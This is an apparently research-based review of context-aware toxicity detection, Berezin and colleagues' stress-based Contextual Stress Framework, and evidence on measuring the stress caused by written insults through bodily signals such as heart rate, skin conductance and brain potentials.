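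### Classifiers given the conversation

Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several classifiers with and without the parent comment and tested them on comments that raters had judged in context. They measured the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. BERT, a Google language model often adapted for classification, reached 75.9% without the parent and at most 74.6% with it. Perspective rose from 79.3% to 81.9% when they pasted the parent in front of the comment, but the gain was smaller than the standard error of either figure. Each test contained only about 30 toxic comments, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

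The forum example shows why such gains are hard to find. A classifier that sees no context and always matches the raters who saw none would be right on 951 of the 1,000 comments. Suppose a second classifier also reads the parent, which helps it correct a third of the 49 errors (about 16) but misleads it on 1% of the other comments (about 10). Its accuracy would be only 0.6 percentage points higher, even though it gets many more of the difficult cases right.

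Xenos and colleagues found that adding the parent comment lowered Perspective's error on comments where context had changed the share of toxic votes by at least 0.2, but made no visible difference across all 10,000 comments.

In Menini and colleagues' experiments, BERT's F1 for abusive tweets was 0.83 when they trained and tested it on tweets and labels without context. It fell to 0.57 when they used labels from raters who had read the thread and gave BERT the preceding tweet. Giving BERT more of the thread didn't help, and equalising the number of abusive tweets in the two datasets didn't close the gap. The result shows that labels made with context are harder to predict, probably because swear words are a less reliable clue. It doesn't show that the preceding tweets made BERT's predictions worse, because they changed the labels and the input together and never tested a classifier without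 context on the labels made with context.

Later results are mixed too. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists studies in which article titles or earlier comments raised F1 by two to six points, and others in which generic context made no difference or hurt performance. It concludes that researchers need to select context carefully, which fits these results.

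### Language models and conversations in 2025 and 2026

Most detectors still judge isolated comments, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026). Newer datasets increasingly include the surrounding conversation. For example, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had people label Reddit comments inside their threads for *ToxiREX*. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a language model instead labels an entire discussion between programmers as toxic if the discussion's language "could make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome". It also scores hostility towards people separately from harsh words about code. Labelling whole discussions lets the model take escalation into account, but doesn't identify the message that caused the trouble.

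Yue and Vance tested whether language models use a parent comment as human raters do, and found that the models they tested did not. Human raters who saw the parent gave fewer toxic labels, but showing it to Claude Haiku raised the share of replies it flagged from 22.4% to 30.9%. Haiku also wrongly reported that toxicity rose with reply depth, and seeing the parent increased that rise from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level among replies. The original raters had not seen the parents, but this does not seem to explain why Haiku's results differed from theirs. Raters who did see the parents found that toxicity fell slightly with depth, by 0.13 points per level, while Haiku reported a rise of 1.92 points per level on the same comments.

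The effect differed between models. Claude Sonnet's false rise hardly changed (1.41 and 1.42), while that of Qwen, an open model, went from almost zero on isolated comments to 0.72. The word "you" also accounts for less of the false rise when the model is given the parent comment. In exchanges where at least one comment addressed someone, rewriting "you" in the third person in both comments removed only a quarter of Haiku's false rise, compared with two thirds on isolated comments. Haiku seems to treat something else about a back-and-forth exchange as a sign of toxicity.

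Seeing the parent comment also strengthened the link between toxic comments and toxic replies in people's labels but weakened it in models' labels. Raters who hadn't seen the parent were 2.48 times as likely to label a reply toxic if its parent was toxic, and raters who had seen it were 3.36 times as likely. Haiku's ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.24 when it was given the parent, and the ratios for the two open models tested on the same comments also fell. One reason seems to be that toxic replies look milder next to toxic parents. When given the parent, Haiku flagged 69% of toxic replies to toxic comments and 73% of toxic replies to civil ones. There was no gap when it wasn't given the parent.

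However, the increase from 2.48 to 3.36 may not come from seeing the parent comment. The raters who saw it called only about 120 of 9,903 replies toxic, and a stricter standard raises the ratio even when raters don't see the parent. The original raters of the news comments saw no parent comments, yet the ratio across all those comments is 3.72 when a comment counts as toxic only if at least 80% of its raters called it toxic.

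### Context as a clue and context as part of toxicity

All these classifiers fit the formula *y = f(x, C)*, where *x* is the text, *C* is the context and *y* is the label. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) argue in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* that adding *C* improves the prediction without changing what the classifiers predict. The usual view is still that each message has one correct label, which context helps to identify. Berezin and colleagues instead treat toxicity as a property of a message as a particular audience receives it in a particular context, so the same words can have different correct values when the audience or context changes.

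Suppose Ana and Ben have insulted each other affectionately for years. When Ben's call drops, Ana writes "Useless as ever" in the team chat. Their longtime colleagues laugh. A trainee who joined that morning knows the two are friends, but still thinks this is no way to talk at work and is upset by it.

A researcher who wants a single label shows ten raters the message, the chat and a note about the friendship. Eight say the message isn't toxic, so the researcher labels it "not toxic", regardless of the trainee's reaction. Under that label, a detector that uses the context to clear the message is right, and one that sees only the text and flags it is wrong. Berezin and colleagues would instead measure the message's toxicity separately for the old colleagues, where it is low, and for the trainee, where it is high. The detector that cleared the message would then be right about the colleagues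 but wrong about the trainee, and more information about Ana and Ben's friendship would not fix that error.

If *C* includes the reader, *f(x, C)* can also return two values, so the formula alone does not settle the disagreement, which is about what *y* stands for. The trainee's reaction is at most evidence about *y* if *y* is the verdict of a reasonable, well-informed person, but it is the thing to be measured if *y* is a particular audience's response. The second definition is less convenient in practice, because a label measured for one audience cannot simply be reused for another.

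Both views predict that verdicts will change with the conversation, so the rating experiments cannot show which is right. When adding context changed a label, Pavlopoulos and colleagues call the label given without it "wrong", which assumes that the comment has one right label. Berezin and colleagues could reply that the raters without context correctly judged a different event, in which a stranger reads the comment outside its thread. A better test would be to give two audiences all the relevant background and see whether they still disagree.

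The experiments also tested only a little context. Berezin and colleagues count surrounding text as one of five kinds of context, which also include the participants' relationship and their culture. Menini and colleagues' raters could sometimes infer from a joking tone that two users were friends, but they had no way to check. Xenos and colleagues recruited raters from seven English-speaking countries but chose not to examine differences in social norms. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed more of the thread, workers tended to ignore the context altogether. The 5% figure is therefore not an upper limit on how much context matters. In all three experiments, the raters were reading other people's conversations, and nobody asked the people being addressed how they had taken the comments.

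## How does a definition based on stress work?

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi define the toxicity of a message by its effect on the people who receive it. They reach this view in their 2023 paper because machine learning needs a clear target. Researchers train a program by adjusting it to reduce its errors against that target, which might be an amount of money or the kind of animal in a picture. Without a clear target, they can't tell whether a new toxicity detector is better than the old one.

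### The argument of 2023

They look for the target in the purpose of toxicity detection, and the argument goes as follows:

1. Detection exists to protect people from harm, specifically from stress.
2. Social threats cause stress. An insult threatens its target and the target's reputation. It is stressful even for onlookers, because it shows them who might attack them and that there is conflict nearby.
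3. Researchers can measure stress, for instance through hormones or heart rate, so it can serve as the target.
4. Norms decide which words are threatening. People who hear a word recall what they know about it, including the attitude of those who use it and its effect on listeners. They then react according to what their morality and rules of conversation allow. Societies make such norms to prevent what causes stress, and people feel stress when someone breaks them.
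5. Norms depend on context. A "fag break" is a pause for a cigarette in Britain, but the same word is a slur when it refers to a gay man. "Nice" meant "foolish" in the 14th century, so a program that reads letters from that time should treat it as an insult.

One stress-based definition describes toxicity as the characteristic of "causing stress by contradiction of accepted morality and norms of interaction", given the situational and verbal context.

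The stress-based definition rests on the claim that detection exists to prevent stress, but detection can reasonably serve other purposes. A newspaper may care more about keeping its readers in the discussion. A developer who filters training data removes text that only a program would process at that stage. To apply the definition, the developer has to imagine an audience, either for the original text or for the language model's later output.

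The claim that people feel stress when someone breaks a norm is also too simple. A theory of norm violations, summarised by the University of Amsterdam, describes three reactions. People who find a violation disruptive feel anger, disgust or contempt, and they confront, punish or gossip about the violator. Those who feel personally threatened become afraid and tend to tolerate or avoid the behaviour. Those who expect to benefit may feel admiration or gratitude, and may even copy the violator. For example, colleagues may be delighted when a junior employee breaks a norm of the meeting by interrupting a bullying manager.

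The definition holds up against this objection because it requires stress as well as a broken norm. The objection is a bigger problem for the shortcut that Berezin and colleagues proposed, which estimates stress from other people's negative reactions on the grounds that worse violations provoke stronger ones. If frightened people put up with abuse or quietly avoid it, there would be few such reactions to count.

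### From an objective measure to a perceived one

The 2023 paper describes its definition as "designed to be objective and context-aware". The 2025 versions, titled *Redefining Toxicity*, still had "Objective" in their subtitle. They criticised most detectors for treating toxicity as a property of the text, and described it instead as "a socially emergent stress signal". Berezin and colleagues also added a metric called PONOS, the share of a message's replies that are negative, and tested their approach on a new dataset.

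The October 2026 version presents the Contextual Stress Framework (CSF), which treats toxicity as a property of a communicative event, not of a text. It separates two quantities that the 2023 definition combined in one phrase: how far the audience sees the message as breaking a norm, and how much stress the message causes. It also no longer calls the definition objective.

Dropping the word "objective" was right, though it gives up part of what made the original 2023 proposal attractive. "Objective" can mean that the result doesn't depend on who does the measuring. A measurement of stress could be objective in this sense, even though the same message upsets one reader and not another. But whether a message breaks a norm depends on what the audience thinks of it, and no instrument can change that. Researchers could still measure stress, one of the two quantities in the definition, without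 asking anyone for an opinion, if the bodily signals turn out to be good enough.

The 2026 version also contains no experiments, although it refers to a separate anonymous paper written at about the same time. The 2025 experiments don't make up for this, because PONOS is a single number and can't show whether people replied negatively because a message broke a norm, because it upset them, or both.

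### The formula for one audience

The CSF describes an event as

*e* = (*x*, *C*, *a*)

where *x* is the text, *C* the context and *a* the audience, which may be one person or a community. In 2023 Berezin and colleagues had mentioned only situational and verbal context. The CSF has five kinds, which include the surrounding conversation, the setting, the culture and the relationship between the people involved. All four of these affect how people take Ana's "Useless as ever" in the team chat.

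Each event has two values between 0 and 1. Perceived norm violation, *v*, is the degree to which the audience sees the message as breaking moral or conversational rules that apply there. Attributable stress, *s*, is the stress that comes from the message and not from something else. A reader who was already tense about a deadline shouldn't raise the score of every message that arrives that afternoon. Toxicity is a function of the two:

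*T*(*e*) = *g*(*v*, *s*)

Berezin and colleagues allow any *g* that never falls when *v* or *s* rises and is zero when either of them is zero. The product, *v* × *s*, meets both conditions, and so does the smaller of the two values.

The condition about zero rules out many obvious choices, such as an average. If toxicity were an average, a message that breaks no norm but causes a stress of 0.9 would have a toxicity of 0.45. Definitions based on harm alone have the same problem, since they can count a doctor's diagnosis as toxic.

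### Four cases

The values of *v* and *s* in this table are invented, but they show how the formula treats four kinds of message.

| Message | *v* | *s* | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult that hurts its target | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Bad news, politely delivered | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| An insult in Chinese to someone who reads no Chinese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An unwelcome joke, kindly meant | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

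The definition gives the results most people would expect for the insult and the bad news. The bad news causes more stress than the insult, but its toxicity is zero because the person who receives it sees no broken norm.

The Chinese insult scores zero because *v* is a *perceived* violation, and this reader perceives only characters. If a friend who knows Chinese reads the same message, that is a different event, and its values may be as high as those of the ordinary insult. If the first reader translates the message with software an hour later, the context has changed and the score may rise from zero to 0.63. Such a change makes sense if the question is whether the message has hurt anyone yet, rather than whether the words themselves are toxic. But a moderator usually has to decide before most of the audience has seen the message, and so needs a forecast of its toxicity for likely readers,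 including those who will understand it. The zero for this one reader is of little use for that.

The joke is toxic to some extent even though the speaker meant well, because the formula has no term for intention. Intention can still matter indirectly, since a listener who knows that the speaker is fond of them may see less of a violation and feel less stress, which lowers both values. If the listener doesn't know this, or knows it and is hurt anyway, the speaker's kindness doesn't lower them. This seems right for a measure of harm, but it would be a poor basis for blaming or punishing the speaker, because people usually base those judgments heavily on what the speaker intended and could have foreseen.

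A mixture of two of these cases is harder. Suppose a manager dismisses an employee by email and is slightly rude about it, so that *v* is 0.3, *s* is 0.9, and their product is 0.27. If the manager is just as rude in a message about lunch, *v* is still 0.3 but *s* is only 0.1, so the product is 0.03. The dismissal scores nine times as toxic, mostly because losing a job is stressful and only slightly because of the rudeness.

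This happens if *s* includes all the stress that the message causes. The 2023 wording avoided the problem in principle, because it counted only stress caused *by* the breach of norms. One could restore that link by comparing the rude email with a polite one that has the same content. If the polite version causes a stress of 0.8 in similar people, the rudeness accounts for only 0.1, and the two messages get the same score. But this requires a polite version of each message and a second group of readers, so it would take roughly twice the work.

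### The judgement that remains

"Breaks the rules that apply here" is hardly less subjective than "rude" and "disrespectful", which critics of the usual definition criticize as subjective. People who disagree over whether "I don't like you" is rude will presumably also disagree over whether it breaks a norm.

In the CSF, however, *v* describes how a specified audience sees the message, so a researcher can check a claim about *v* by asking members of that audience. This is an improvement, but if the researcher instead pays strangers to guess what the audience would think, the labels will again depend on the labelers' own ideas of good manners and may be no better than before.

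Berezin and colleagues argued in 2023 that norms vary between countries but are consistent within them. This would make *v* easier to estimate, because a few members of a society could speak for the rest. However, the study they cite, a survey of 57 societies by Eriksson and colleagues, is about which *responses* to norm violations people find appropriate. People might agree that gossip is a fair response to rudeness and still disagree about whether a particular comment was rude. The low agreement among raters on most toxicity datasets suggests that such disagreement is common.

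Perceived violation also depends on the audience's norms. Berezin and colleagues use a judge's verdict as an example of something stressful but not toxic. A convicted man who accepts the court's authority has a *v* near zero, but one who is sure that the court has wronged him might have a *v* of 0.7 and an *s* of 0.9. The product is then 0.63 and the minimum 0.70, the same as for the insult in the table. Similarly, a fair complaint about a manager's sexism may be highly toxic to the manager. A defender of the CSF can accept these results, because they describe how one person received a message without implying that anyone should delete it. But then a moderator can't use *T* alone to decide what to remove, and somebody still has to decide whose reaction should count.

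### Existing detectors as estimates of norm violation

Berezin and colleagues suggest keeping existing detectors and treating their scores as estimates of *v*. This would save years of work, and it is sensible because the labels behind these detectors mostly record whether raters found a comment rude, which is close to whether they saw a norm broken.

Under this reading, a detector's score is more informative when it is low, because neither the product nor the minimum can be larger than *v*. If *v* is 0.1, toxicity is at most 0.1, however much stress the message causes, but if *v* is 0.9, toxicity can be anything from 0 to 0.9, depending on *s*. A detector that estimated *v* perfectly could rule out high toxicity when *v* is low, but it could not by itself show that a message is toxic.

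Real detectors estimate *v* imperfectly, and the CSF does not correct their errors. A language model that reacts to the word "you" will overestimate *v* for replies. A text-only detector will miss sarcasm that is obvious from the thread, so it may clear messages it shouldn't. Its score also reflects the norms of whoever labelled its training data, whereas *v* should reflect the audience's.

*Anti-AI in the Wild*, a November 2026 study of Reddit, compares toxicity in general AI communities with toxicity in polarised ones, whose names or descriptions state that they exist to support, oppose or regularly debate AI. Its toxicity labels use only the title and body of each post, and leave out the comments and the name of the community. A post saying that AI artists are thieves would therefore get the same label in a forum for opponents of AI as in one for AI artists. If toxicity is a property of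 the text, the comparison is fair because it holds every community to one standard. Under the CSF, the labels leave out most of what matters, since the opponents would probably see no violation and the artists would. Both the toxicity of the text and a community's reaction to it are legitimate things to measure, but the reaction can't be measured from the text alone.

### Two systems that follow the definition and disagree

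Because *g* is open, two developers can both satisfy the CSF and still rank the same messages differently. Suppose message A is a crude insult that only mildly bothers its target, with *v* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.3. Message B is a borderline remark that bothers its target somewhat more, with *v* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5.

| Message | *v* | *s* | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
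| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A moderator with time for only one message would look at A under the product and at B under the minimum. The developers agree about *v* and *s*, so more measurement can't settle which is right. They disagree about how much a severe breach should make up for mild stress. It makes up for some of it under the product but none under the minimum, where raising *v* from 0.3 to 0.9 would leave A's score unchanged.

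A developer who uses the product will also flag fewer messages at any given threshold than one who uses the minimum, because the product of two numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than the smaller of them. At a threshold of 0.4, the unwelcome joke counts as toxic under the minimum but not under the product.

Agreeing on the product would not be enough either, because the ranking can depend on how researchers scale stress. Suppose a second laboratory reports the square of the first one's stress values. Its scale also runs from 0 to 1 and puts every message in the same order of stressfulness, so nothing in the data shows which scale is better. Message A now has an *s* of 0.09 and a product of about 0.08, while B has an *s* of 0.25 and a product of about 0.13, which reverses their ranking. The minimum has a similar problem, because using it means treating a stress of 0.5 as more than a norm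 violation of 0.4, although the two have no common unit.

One defence of leaving *g* open is that different users need different functions. Moderators of a children's game might want to act on small amounts of stress, while those of a political forum might tolerate a good deal of it. The usual definition hides a similar choice, since nobody said how Jigsaw's raters should weigh rudeness against the likelihood that a comment would make people leave. The CSF at least makes the choice explicit. But "toxicity" then names a family of measures, and two papers' CSF toxicity results would be comparable only if both used the same *g* and the same scales. Otherwise, the CSF would repeat the confusion among existing datasets.

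### Targets who shrug abuse off

A politician who gets hundreds of abusive messages a week may hardly notice another. If *v* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.1, the product is 0.09. The same message to someone who has never received abuse might have an *s* of 0.7 and a product of 0.63. By this measure, a harassment campaign becomes less toxic as its target gets used to it, and a moderation system that relied on *T* could give the least protection to the people who get the most abuse.

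This follows from the condition that toxicity is zero when stress is zero, so no choice of *g* avoids it in that case. If *s* is zero for a reader, even the worst slur has zero toxicity for that reader. People who define hate speech as an attack on someone's dignity would find this unacceptable, because they think the wrong doesn't depend on whether the target is upset.

Berezin and colleagues' 2023 argument that even witnessing an insult is stressful offers a partial reply, because a moderator could also measure the stress on onlookers. A message that the politician ignores may alarm their younger colleagues. This works for public abuse, but not for a private message that only its hardened target will read. To remove such a message, a platform would have to rely on *v* alone, and would be treating it as a serious breach of norms, not as toxic in the CSF's sense.

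People may also get used to abuse less than they think. Someone may say that insults no longer bother them while their body still reacts. A physiological measure would then give a higher *s* than a questionnaire.

### The contrastive tests

Berezin and colleagues propose five contrastive tests, in which researchers compare closely matched events to see whether toxicity changes when it should. The formula shows what such comparisons have to separate:

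- **Context.** If the text and the audience stay the same, a change in context can change *v* and *s*. The same listener hears "useless as ever" from a friend and then from a new boss.
- **Audience.** If the text and the surrounding situation stay the same, two audiences can still differ. The Chinese insult goes to someone who reads Chinese and to someone who doesn't.
- **Norm violation without a change in stress.** Bad news and an insult that are equally stressful should have very different toxicity.
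- **Stress without a change in norm violation.** Two targets who both find a message outrageous should have different scores if it upsets only one of them.

It is hard to compare audiences without also changing the context. If researchers replace Ana's colleagues with strangers, for example, they also change the audience's relationship to the speaker. It would be more informative to compare two groups that have the same relationship to the speaker but different norms, perhaps two groups of newcomers from workplaces with different habits of teasing.

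No study that refers to the CSF by name appears to have run the tests as of early December 2026. The closest work to the comparison of contexts compares verdicts on text shown with and without the surrounding conversation, such as Menini and colleagues' experiment on tweets. Yue and Vance did the same with language models, but they didn't specify the audience, because their 0-to-100 question referred only to comments likely to make "people" leave a discussion. Both experiments collected verdicts from third parties, which at best estimate *v*, and did not measure *s*.

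Such tests could show whether the definition is worth using, but they could not prove it false, because people are free to define a word as they like. If stress nearly always rises and falls with perceived norm violation in real conversations, then *s* adds little, and moderators could ask the audience what it thinks of a message instead of measuring stress. The CSF is useful only if one is often high when the other is low in the messages that moderators have to judge, and finding that out requires a way to measure the stress caused by a few written words.

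## Can the stress a text causes be measured in the body?

In 2023, Berezin and colleagues proposed measuring toxicity through stress hormones in blood, saliva or urine, or through quicker signals such as heart rate, pupil size and sweat. Instruments can record the body's reactions to insults and rejection, but it is much harder to show that a reaction is stress rather than attention or effort, and that a particular comment caused it.

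### What each signal registers

A threat sets off two reactions in the body. The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, responds within seconds and makes the heart beat faster and the palms sweat. A slower chain of glands, the hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal axis, releases the hormone cortisol. *Personalized Stress Detection Using Biosignals from Wearables* lists eight signals that wearable devices can use to detect stress, including heart activity, breathing, skin temperature and brain activity. The signals that researchers are most likely to use with readers differ in speed and in what else affects them:

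| Signal | What it registers | Speed | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortisol in saliva | Activity of the hormonal stress system | Peaks after about 20 minutes | Time of day, pregnancy, some illnesses |
| Heart rate | Balance of the nerves that speed up and slow the heart | Seconds | Movement, caffeine, attention |
| Heart-rate variability | Variation in the time between beats, which often falls under stress | Needs many beats | Breathing, posture |
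| Skin conductance | Sweat on the fingers or palm | 1 to 4 seconds | Attention, surprise, heat |
| Pupil size | Arousal and mental effort | About a second | Light |
| Brain potentials | Small voltage changes on the scalp | From about 0.2 seconds | Attention, word meaning, blinks |

Cortisol rises too slowly to measure the stress caused by a single comment. It takes about 20 minutes to peak, and someone who reads a comment every ten seconds will have read 120 more by then. A saliva sample can't show which one raised it. Heart rate changes faster, but a threat doesn't always change it in the same direction. The heart often slows briefly when something catches a person's attention and then speeds up, so the result can depend on whether a researcher looks at the first few seconds or the first few minutes. Brain potentials are the fastest, but they are so small that researchers have to average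 many readings to see them.

### The claim of 90% accuracy

Berezin and colleagues wrote in 2023 and again in 2025 that a combination of such signals can estimate stress with over 90% accuracy. They cite a 2019 review of stress detection by Giannakakis and colleagues, but don't say what caused the stress in the underlying studies.

Studies in this field usually cause stress with mental arithmetic, the Stroop test (naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour), or the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech and do sums in front of judges. Researchers then train a program to distinguish recordings made under stress from those made without it. One such program reached 90.19% on recordings from driving and mental arithmetic. Reading is not among these standard stressors, and recordings of people reading insults are surely harder to distinguish from recordings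 of people reading compliments than recordings of a public speech are from recordings of quiet rest.

High accuracy may also require calibrating the program to each person. *An improved biometric stress monitoring solution for working employees* describes earlier work by Nkurikiyeyezu and colleagues in which a general model reached 42.5% accuracy, and calibrating it with 100 samples raised this to 95.2%. A platform that applied a general model to strangers could not expect the higher accuracy.

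Even a program that was right 90% of the time would raise many false alarms, because most comments are not stressful. Suppose 20 of 1,000 comments cause a reader stress, and the program correctly classifies 90% of both the stressful comments and the rest. It would detect 18 of the 20 but also report stress after 98 of the other 980, so fewer than one in six of its alarms would be right.

The 2026 version of the proposal drops the 90% figure. Berezin and colleagues now say that the non-invasive signals correlate strongly with stress and with responses to social threat, and that they can be measured in focus groups and controlled experiments. This claim is more cautious, but it still leaves open whether the signals can be used to measure stress caused by written messages.

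### How the body responds to written insults

The most direct evidence comes from *Do People Get Used to Insulting Language?* (2022), in which Struiksma, De Mulder and Van Berkum recorded the brain potentials and skin conductance of 79 female students in Utrecht as they read statements on a screen. The statements were insults ("Linda is horrible"), compliments ("Linda is impressive") or neutral descriptions ("Linda is Dutch"). Half used the participant's own name and half used another woman's. Each participant read 540 statements, including 90 insults about herself. The instructions attributed the statements to three men called Bram, Daan and Paul.

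Insults produced a larger brain response than compliments between 200 and 250 milliseconds after the key word appeared. This response, called the P2, is a sign that something has quickly caught a person's attention. The difference was 0.76 microvolts (p < 0.001), and it was just as large in the last third of the session as in the first. A later response, which reflects more deliberate processing, was also larger for insults at first, but that difference had disappeared by the last third.

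Skin conductance did not distinguish insults from compliments (p = 0.85), and neutral descriptions produced more of it than either (p < 0.001). A researcher using skin conductance to measure stress would therefore have rated neutral statements such as "Linda is Dutch" as more stressful than insults such as "Linda is horrible". Struiksma and colleagues could not confidently explain this result, though some of the neutral statements, such as one describing a woman as "a person", may have puzzled readers.

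The P2 looks more promising because it at least separates insults from other statements. But the P2 was no larger when the insult was about the participant than when it was about the other woman. Struiksma and colleagues think the P2 effect comes from the stored emotional meaning of words like "bitch", which readers retrieve before they work out who the sentence is about. If so, the P2 is a poor measure of toxicity as Berezin and colleagues define it because, like a list of slurs, it would depend on the word and not on the audience.

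Berezin and colleagues also cite this study to support their claim that even witnessing an insult causes stress. The threat to onlookers appears in the study only as a reason to expect that insults keep their effect when repeated. In the experiment, insults about another woman attracted as much early attention as insults about the participant herself, but this is not evidence that they caused stress.

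But the experiment is only weak evidence against the proposal. The participants knew they were in a laboratory and probably didn't believe that a real Daan was insulting them, although some said afterwards that they had felt insulted. Earlier experiments found raised skin conductance in response to taboo words and reprimands. A realistic test would need hurtful remarks from people whose opinion matters to the participant, and Struiksma and colleagues doubt that current ethical standards would allow that.

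### Hurt feelings without measurable stress

Experiments on social exclusion use a more convincing social situation, but they don't use written messages. In the computer game Cyberball, participants believe they are playing catch with other people online, but a program controls the other players and can make them stop throwing the ball to the participant.

In *Rapid heartbeat, but dry palms* (Iffland, Sansen and colleagues, 2014), 50 people played the game, and half of them never got the ball again after the first two throws. Heart rate rose in the excluded group and fell in the included group (p < 0.05). Skin conductance rose in both groups, with no sign of a difference between them (p = 0.85). The excluded players also reported more anger and less happiness. Whether exclusion appears physically stressful therefore depends on whether one measures heart rate or skin conductance. Iffland and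 colleagues suggest that skin conductance mostly reflected the attention that the game required of everyone.

The heart-rate result is not very secure either. Over the first 150 seconds of the game, analyzed in ten-second intervals, the change in heart rate did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.13). In an earlier experiment, people's hearts slowed when they received about 60 rejections from strangers who had supposedly seen their photograph. Most previous Cyberball studies had found no reliable bodily stress response.

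Kappen, Vanhollebeke and colleagues (2024), in *Acoustic and prosodic speech features reflect physiological stress*, tested whether exclusion is stressful by comparing it with a different kind of social threat. On separate days, the same people played Cyberball and did difficult arithmetic while being compared unfavourably with others. Each task also had a version without the threat. The table shows how much the threat raised each measure, in standard deviations:

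| Measure | Exclusion | Arithmetic with unfavourable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feeling | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Reported stress | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.85 |
| Skin conductance responses | 0.29 (not significant) | 0.72 |

Exclusion made people feel about as bad as the arithmetic did, but only the arithmetic clearly made them stressed. Participants also spoke faster and at a higher pitch only after the arithmetic. The results don't rule out a modest effect of exclusion on reported stress, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.48. Still, they suggest that stress and hurt feelings are different, which is a problem for a definition that gives a message zero toxicity when it causes no stress. Such a definition might give a very low score to a remark that leaves someone sad for an afternoon.

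Insults may be more like the arithmetic task than like exclusion, because both involve judging someone. Research on stress hormones gives this some support. Oppenheimer, Bond and Smith (2024) write in *Social media does not elicit a physiological stress response* that people are most likely to have a bodily stress response when a situation seems uncontrollable, new, challenging or threatening, and that threats to social standing often produce one. A sudden flood of abuse from strangers could easily have several of these features. Berezin and colleagues' proposal would therefore be most likely to work for serious attacks on real people.

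Oppenheimer and colleagues' own experiment tested ordinary scrolling, which is much milder than abuse. On three days in 2019, 59 people aged 13 to 55 spent 20 minutes on their own Facebook or Instagram accounts and 20 minutes watching bland YouTube videos, in random order. In the first 20 minutes, people who started with social media did not differ significantly from those who started with the videos in heart rate (p = 0.827) or cortisol (p = 0.687). But the researchers didn't control or record what people saw, and many had probably chosen feeds they enjoyed. The result is evidence that ordinary scrolling isn't stressful for most people, but it provides very little evidence about abuse.

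None of these four experiments took bodily measurements from targets of real online hate. Targets might react more strongly than students reading sentences about "Linda", because the threat is real, or they might react less. Iffland and colleagues cite studies in which people who had been bullied by their peers had weaker cortisol and heart-rate responses to social stress. If the same is true of online abuse, bodily measurements would not solve the problem of the hardened target, because the target's body may also have become less responsive even though the abuse is no less harmful.

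### Detecting sexist memes from viewers' reactions

Bodily signals might still help a detector even if nobody can say exactly what they measure. Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent (2026) tried this in *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* with 3,984 memes and 16 people. Eight wore eye-tracking glasses and the other eight wore a headset that recorded brain activity, while a smartwatch measured everyone's heart rate. At least two people viewed each meme.

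A model that used only a meme's text and image ranked a random sexist meme above a random non-sexist one 76.8% of the time. Adding brain activity raised this to 78.3%, and adding eye movements and heart rate as well raised it to 79.4%, a statistically significant improvement of 2.6 percentage points over text and image. A model that used only brain activity reached 71.7%, about the same as one that used only the meme's text. The signals therefore contain some information about whether a meme is sexist.

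It is doubtful that this information has much to do with stress. Heart rate showed no significant effect. The clearest differences were in how long people looked at each meme and in how many fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) they made:

| Meme | Average viewing time | Average fixations |
|---|---|---|
| Not sexist | 13.7 seconds | 40.3 |
| Sexist in itself | 15.8 seconds | 44.4 |
| Portrays or condemns sexism | 17.6 seconds | 50.3 |

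People looked longest at memes that portray or condemn sexism, which should be the less harmful of the two sexist categories. Perhaps it takes longer to work out that a meme is criticising what it shows. The fixation counts add little, because they come to just under three per second of viewing time in every row. Arcos and colleagues did not control for how complicated the memes were, so a wordy meme could produce the same pattern whether or not it was sexist.

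They also found that the right pupil narrowed in response to memes that treat people as objects (p = 0.036), and interpreted this as a sign of aversion. Arousal usually widens the pupil, so the direction of this reaction is also open to interpretation.

The largest reported gain is 26.3%, for memes that express misogyny without sexual violence. The detector's F1 for this category rose from 0.259 to 0.327, which is still low, and only 51 memes had this label. More importantly, the model learned to predict the majority vote of six raters on each meme. The bodily signals were extra inputs for predicting that vote, like the conversation in a context-aware classifier. The study therefore does not test whether stress could replace raters' votes as the definition of toxicity.

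People wearing the equipment would also have to look at each new meme before this detector could assess it. Berezin and colleagues point out that a model could learn to predict bodily signals. Everyday use would then not require headsets, but the predictions could only be as good as the measurements used to train the model.

### Why arousal is not the same as harm

Most of the fast signals measure arousal, the body's general readiness to act, which can have pleasant causes. *Short-Term Detection of Dynamic Stress Levels in Exergaming with Wearables* distinguishes *distress*, when demands seem overwhelming and harmful, from *eustress*, when a challenge seems motivating. A woman who reads a sexist comment and eagerly types a rebuttal may have a faster heartbeat than one who reads it and quietly leaves the forum.

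Researchers could also ask readers how they feel. Kappen and colleagues asked people to report their stress and negative feelings, and so could tell that exclusion had upset them without clearly stressing them. A faster heartbeat combined with reported distress is better evidence of harm than either alone. The measurement would then depend partly on the kind of subjective judgement that Berezin and colleagues wanted to avoid. This seems acceptable, since a reader's report of their own distress is much closer to what researchers want to measure than a stranger's guess about whether a comment is rude.

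### Attributing a response to one message

Berezin and colleagues acknowledge that a stress response may coincide with a message without being caused by it. Two of the experiments show how easily a researcher could mistake the cause. Oppenheimer and colleagues' participants had a heart rate 7.3 beats per minute lower in the second phone session than before the first, whichever activity came first. If everyone had used only social media, it would have seemed to calm them, though sitting still or getting used to the experiment may have caused the drop. In Iffland and colleagues' experiment, excluded players' skin conductance rose during the game, and only comparison with the included group showed that exclusion was not the cause. Most earlier studies that reported such a rise had no included group.

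As with the rude dismissal email, the solution is a comparison with a closely matched message:

attributable stress = average response to the message − average response to the matched message

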